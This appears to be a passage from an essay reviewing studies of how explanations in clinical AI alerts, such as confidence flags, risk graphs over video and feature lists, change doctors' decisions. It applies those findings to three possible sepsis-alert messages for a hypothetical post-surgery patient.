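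A message that the model is very confident may give a doctor a reason to check again, even though it adds nothing to the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists and four other physicians to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays with an AI tool. A green box flagged some predictions as unusually confident. Four of the eight said the flag was useful for reconsidering their answer when they disagreed with the AI. One would have wanted a third opinion, and another would have looked for earlier images and more of the patient's history. Others worried that the flag would push them towards the AI's answer.

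In a follow-up experiment, 33 radiologists rated their suspicion of pneumonia on 18 X-rays before and after seeing the AI's answer, with confidence flags on only half of the X-rays. The flags did not bring their ratings measurably closer to the truth, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists may have had little room to improve, because their first answers were already correct for about seven of the eight X-rays on which the researchers tested the flags. Designers of sepsis alerts would also find it hard to use such a flag, because the model's confidence was at least 96% in the cases flagged as high-confidence, whereas most sepsis alerts are false.

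Clinicians can do more with an alert that shows them where to look. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it tested a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations. But the clinicians couldn't say what would help when asked, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

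The model predicted a 1% risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. A clinician called Hanne in the study was slightly worried about the second infant and had decided to see the child again in three months. When the model again predicted a 1% risk, Hanne asked whether she could see what it had detected in the video.

The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second section. The model gave the third infant an 8% risk. Hanne saw no signs of cerebral palsy and thought the prediction broadly matched her assessment, but she still wondered why it wasn't 0% or 1%. The graph showed a higher risk in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague watched them again and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but on its own is usually a coincidence. Wu and colleagues found that clinicians mainly want reasons when they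 disagree with a tool, but Hanne also wanted them when the disagreement was too small to matter.

The clinicians had judged the eighth infant's risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the model estimated it at 76%. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

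This is a rare example of AI output changing a real patient's care when the clinicians disagreed with it. But it involves only one infant, and Hanne might have gone back to the video even if she had seen only the 76% score. She also had a recording to watch, whereas a ward doctor can't replay a patient's last eight hours, although a chart of the readings comes fairly close.

### Which content has changed decisions

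| Content | Evidence that it changes decisions |
|---|---|
| Named treatment | More physicians considered it, and most of those gave it, in simulated cases |
| Unusual or contradictory findings | Most physicians looked again and gave more fluid, in one simulated case |
| Similar patients and other doctors' choices | Some physicians changed their plans in simulated cases |
| Named diseases with passages from the notes | Clinicians changed a few estimates, mostly for diseases that later records didn't confirm |
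| Marked sections of a video | Closer follow-up of one real infant, possibly because of the score alone |
| High-confidence flag | Physicians liked it, but it had no measurable effect on accuracy |
| Recent changes and trends | Reviewers found many of them convincing and clinicians wanted them, but nobody tested their effect |
| Usual risk and current treatment | Clinicians wanted them, but nobody tested their effect |
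| Suggested test | No direct test |

None of these studies compared versions of a sepsis alert on a working ward, so what follows for the hip surgery patient is a prediction.

### Three messages about the hip surgery patient

The woman with the new hip has a pulse of 102, a temperature of 36.9 °C and normal blood pressure. It is now two in the afternoon, and she took her first steps an hour ago. Suppose her record also shows that her breathing rate rose from 12 breaths a minute at six in the morning to 16 at noon and 18 now, and that her lactate rose from 1.0 mmol/L at six to 1.9 now. These breathing and lactate readings are all within the usual range, so a doctor looking only at the latest results would find nothing abnormal except the pulse.

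The hospital could send any of three messages:

1. Sepsis risk above threshold.
2. Sepsis risk above threshold. Pulse 102: +12. Age 74: +6. Recent surgery: +5.
3. Sepsis risk above threshold. Since 6 a.m., breathing rate has risen from 12 to 18 and lactate from 1.0 to 1.9. She takes a beta-blocker, which may be hiding a faster pulse.

| Message | Expectation it changes in the experienced doctor | Expectation it changes in the inexperienced doctor |
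|---|---|---|
| Bare score | None | None, though it may cause some unease |
| Feature list | None; it supports the guess that the pulse caused the alert | That a slightly fast pulse is unimportant, perhaps |
| Recent changes and beta-blocker | That this patient's pulse is fast because of pain | That sepsis always comes with a fever and a racing pulse |

The feature list might even make the experienced doctor more likely to dismiss the alert. This doctor suspected that the model had based the alert on the pulse without any data on the pain, and the list seems to confirm it. Age and recent surgery add nothing, since they apply to most patients on the ward.

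The third message is harder to explain in the same way, because her walk can't account for changes that began hours earlier. Pain might explain the faster breathing, but it explains a rising lactate less well. The beta-blocker also makes a pulse of 102 more worrying than the doctor had assumed. The doctor now has a reason to examine the wound and repeat the lactate. With 20 years of experience, this doctor may also realise that bleeding or a clot in the lung could produce the same readings. The word "sepsis" at the start of the message could make those possibilities easier to miss.

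An inexperienced doctor's illness script for sepsis comes from a textbook, and the message adds values that the script should allow for, such as a pulse slowed by a drug. But a doctor who has learned that a lactate below 2 is normal may see 1.9 and close the alert. The message would probably need one more sentence for this doctor, such as a suggestion to repeat the lactate within two hours and call a senior colleague. Junior clinicians told Blythe and colleagues that scores already helped them start such conversations. A doctor who can report two rising readings and a beta-blocker is also less likely to be told that the cause is only pain.

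The third message has practical difficulties. Few patients recovering normally from a hip replacement have two lactate tests in eight hours, and a clinician who ordered them was probably worried already. The sentence about the beta-blocker can't come from feature attribution either. Someone would have to write it as a rule, or a language model would have to generate it and might invent a drug the patient doesn't take. Many patients with false alerts may also breathe faster after surgery. If this combination of changes is no more common in true alerts than in false ones, the message would be more persuasive without helping clinicians distinguish between them, so a hospital should check this before using it.

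### Simple rules and long messages

A rule that is easy to understand is also easy to misapply. The four physicians who rejected the rule-based display in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* also feared that inexperienced staff would learn wrong or unvalidated rules from it, although three of them had agreed that it was understandable and attractive. The beta-blocker sentence is safer because it states a known effect of the drug rather than a summary of the model. A junior doctor could still overgeneralise from it and suspect sepsis in every patient on a beta-blocker with a normal pulse.

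Thresholds can also mislead clinicians about patients who score below them. Nurses told Blythe and colleagues that some of their staff had failed to act on their own suspicions because a patient's score was still below the alert level. A message that lists reasons for concern might similarly lead clinicians to assume that a patient without one is safe.

Detail also has drawbacks, particularly for nurses. The ventilator display had two levels: the first showed how certain the system was and warned of odd input values, and the second gave fuller explanations. The four physicians found the second level useful, although one looked at the list of influential factors and asked what consequences to draw from it. The four nurses wanted only the first level, and one wrote, "More is less." In the focus groups run by Barda and colleagues, nurses also preferred short, fixed displays with information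 they could act on, while physicians wanted to explore the data.

Both groups of researchers favour a short message with more detail on request. This suits clinicians who are curious or uncertain, but the experienced doctor in the hip surgery case is already satisfied that the patient is in pain and has little reason to open a second screen. The rising breathing rate and lactate would therefore have to appear on the first screen.
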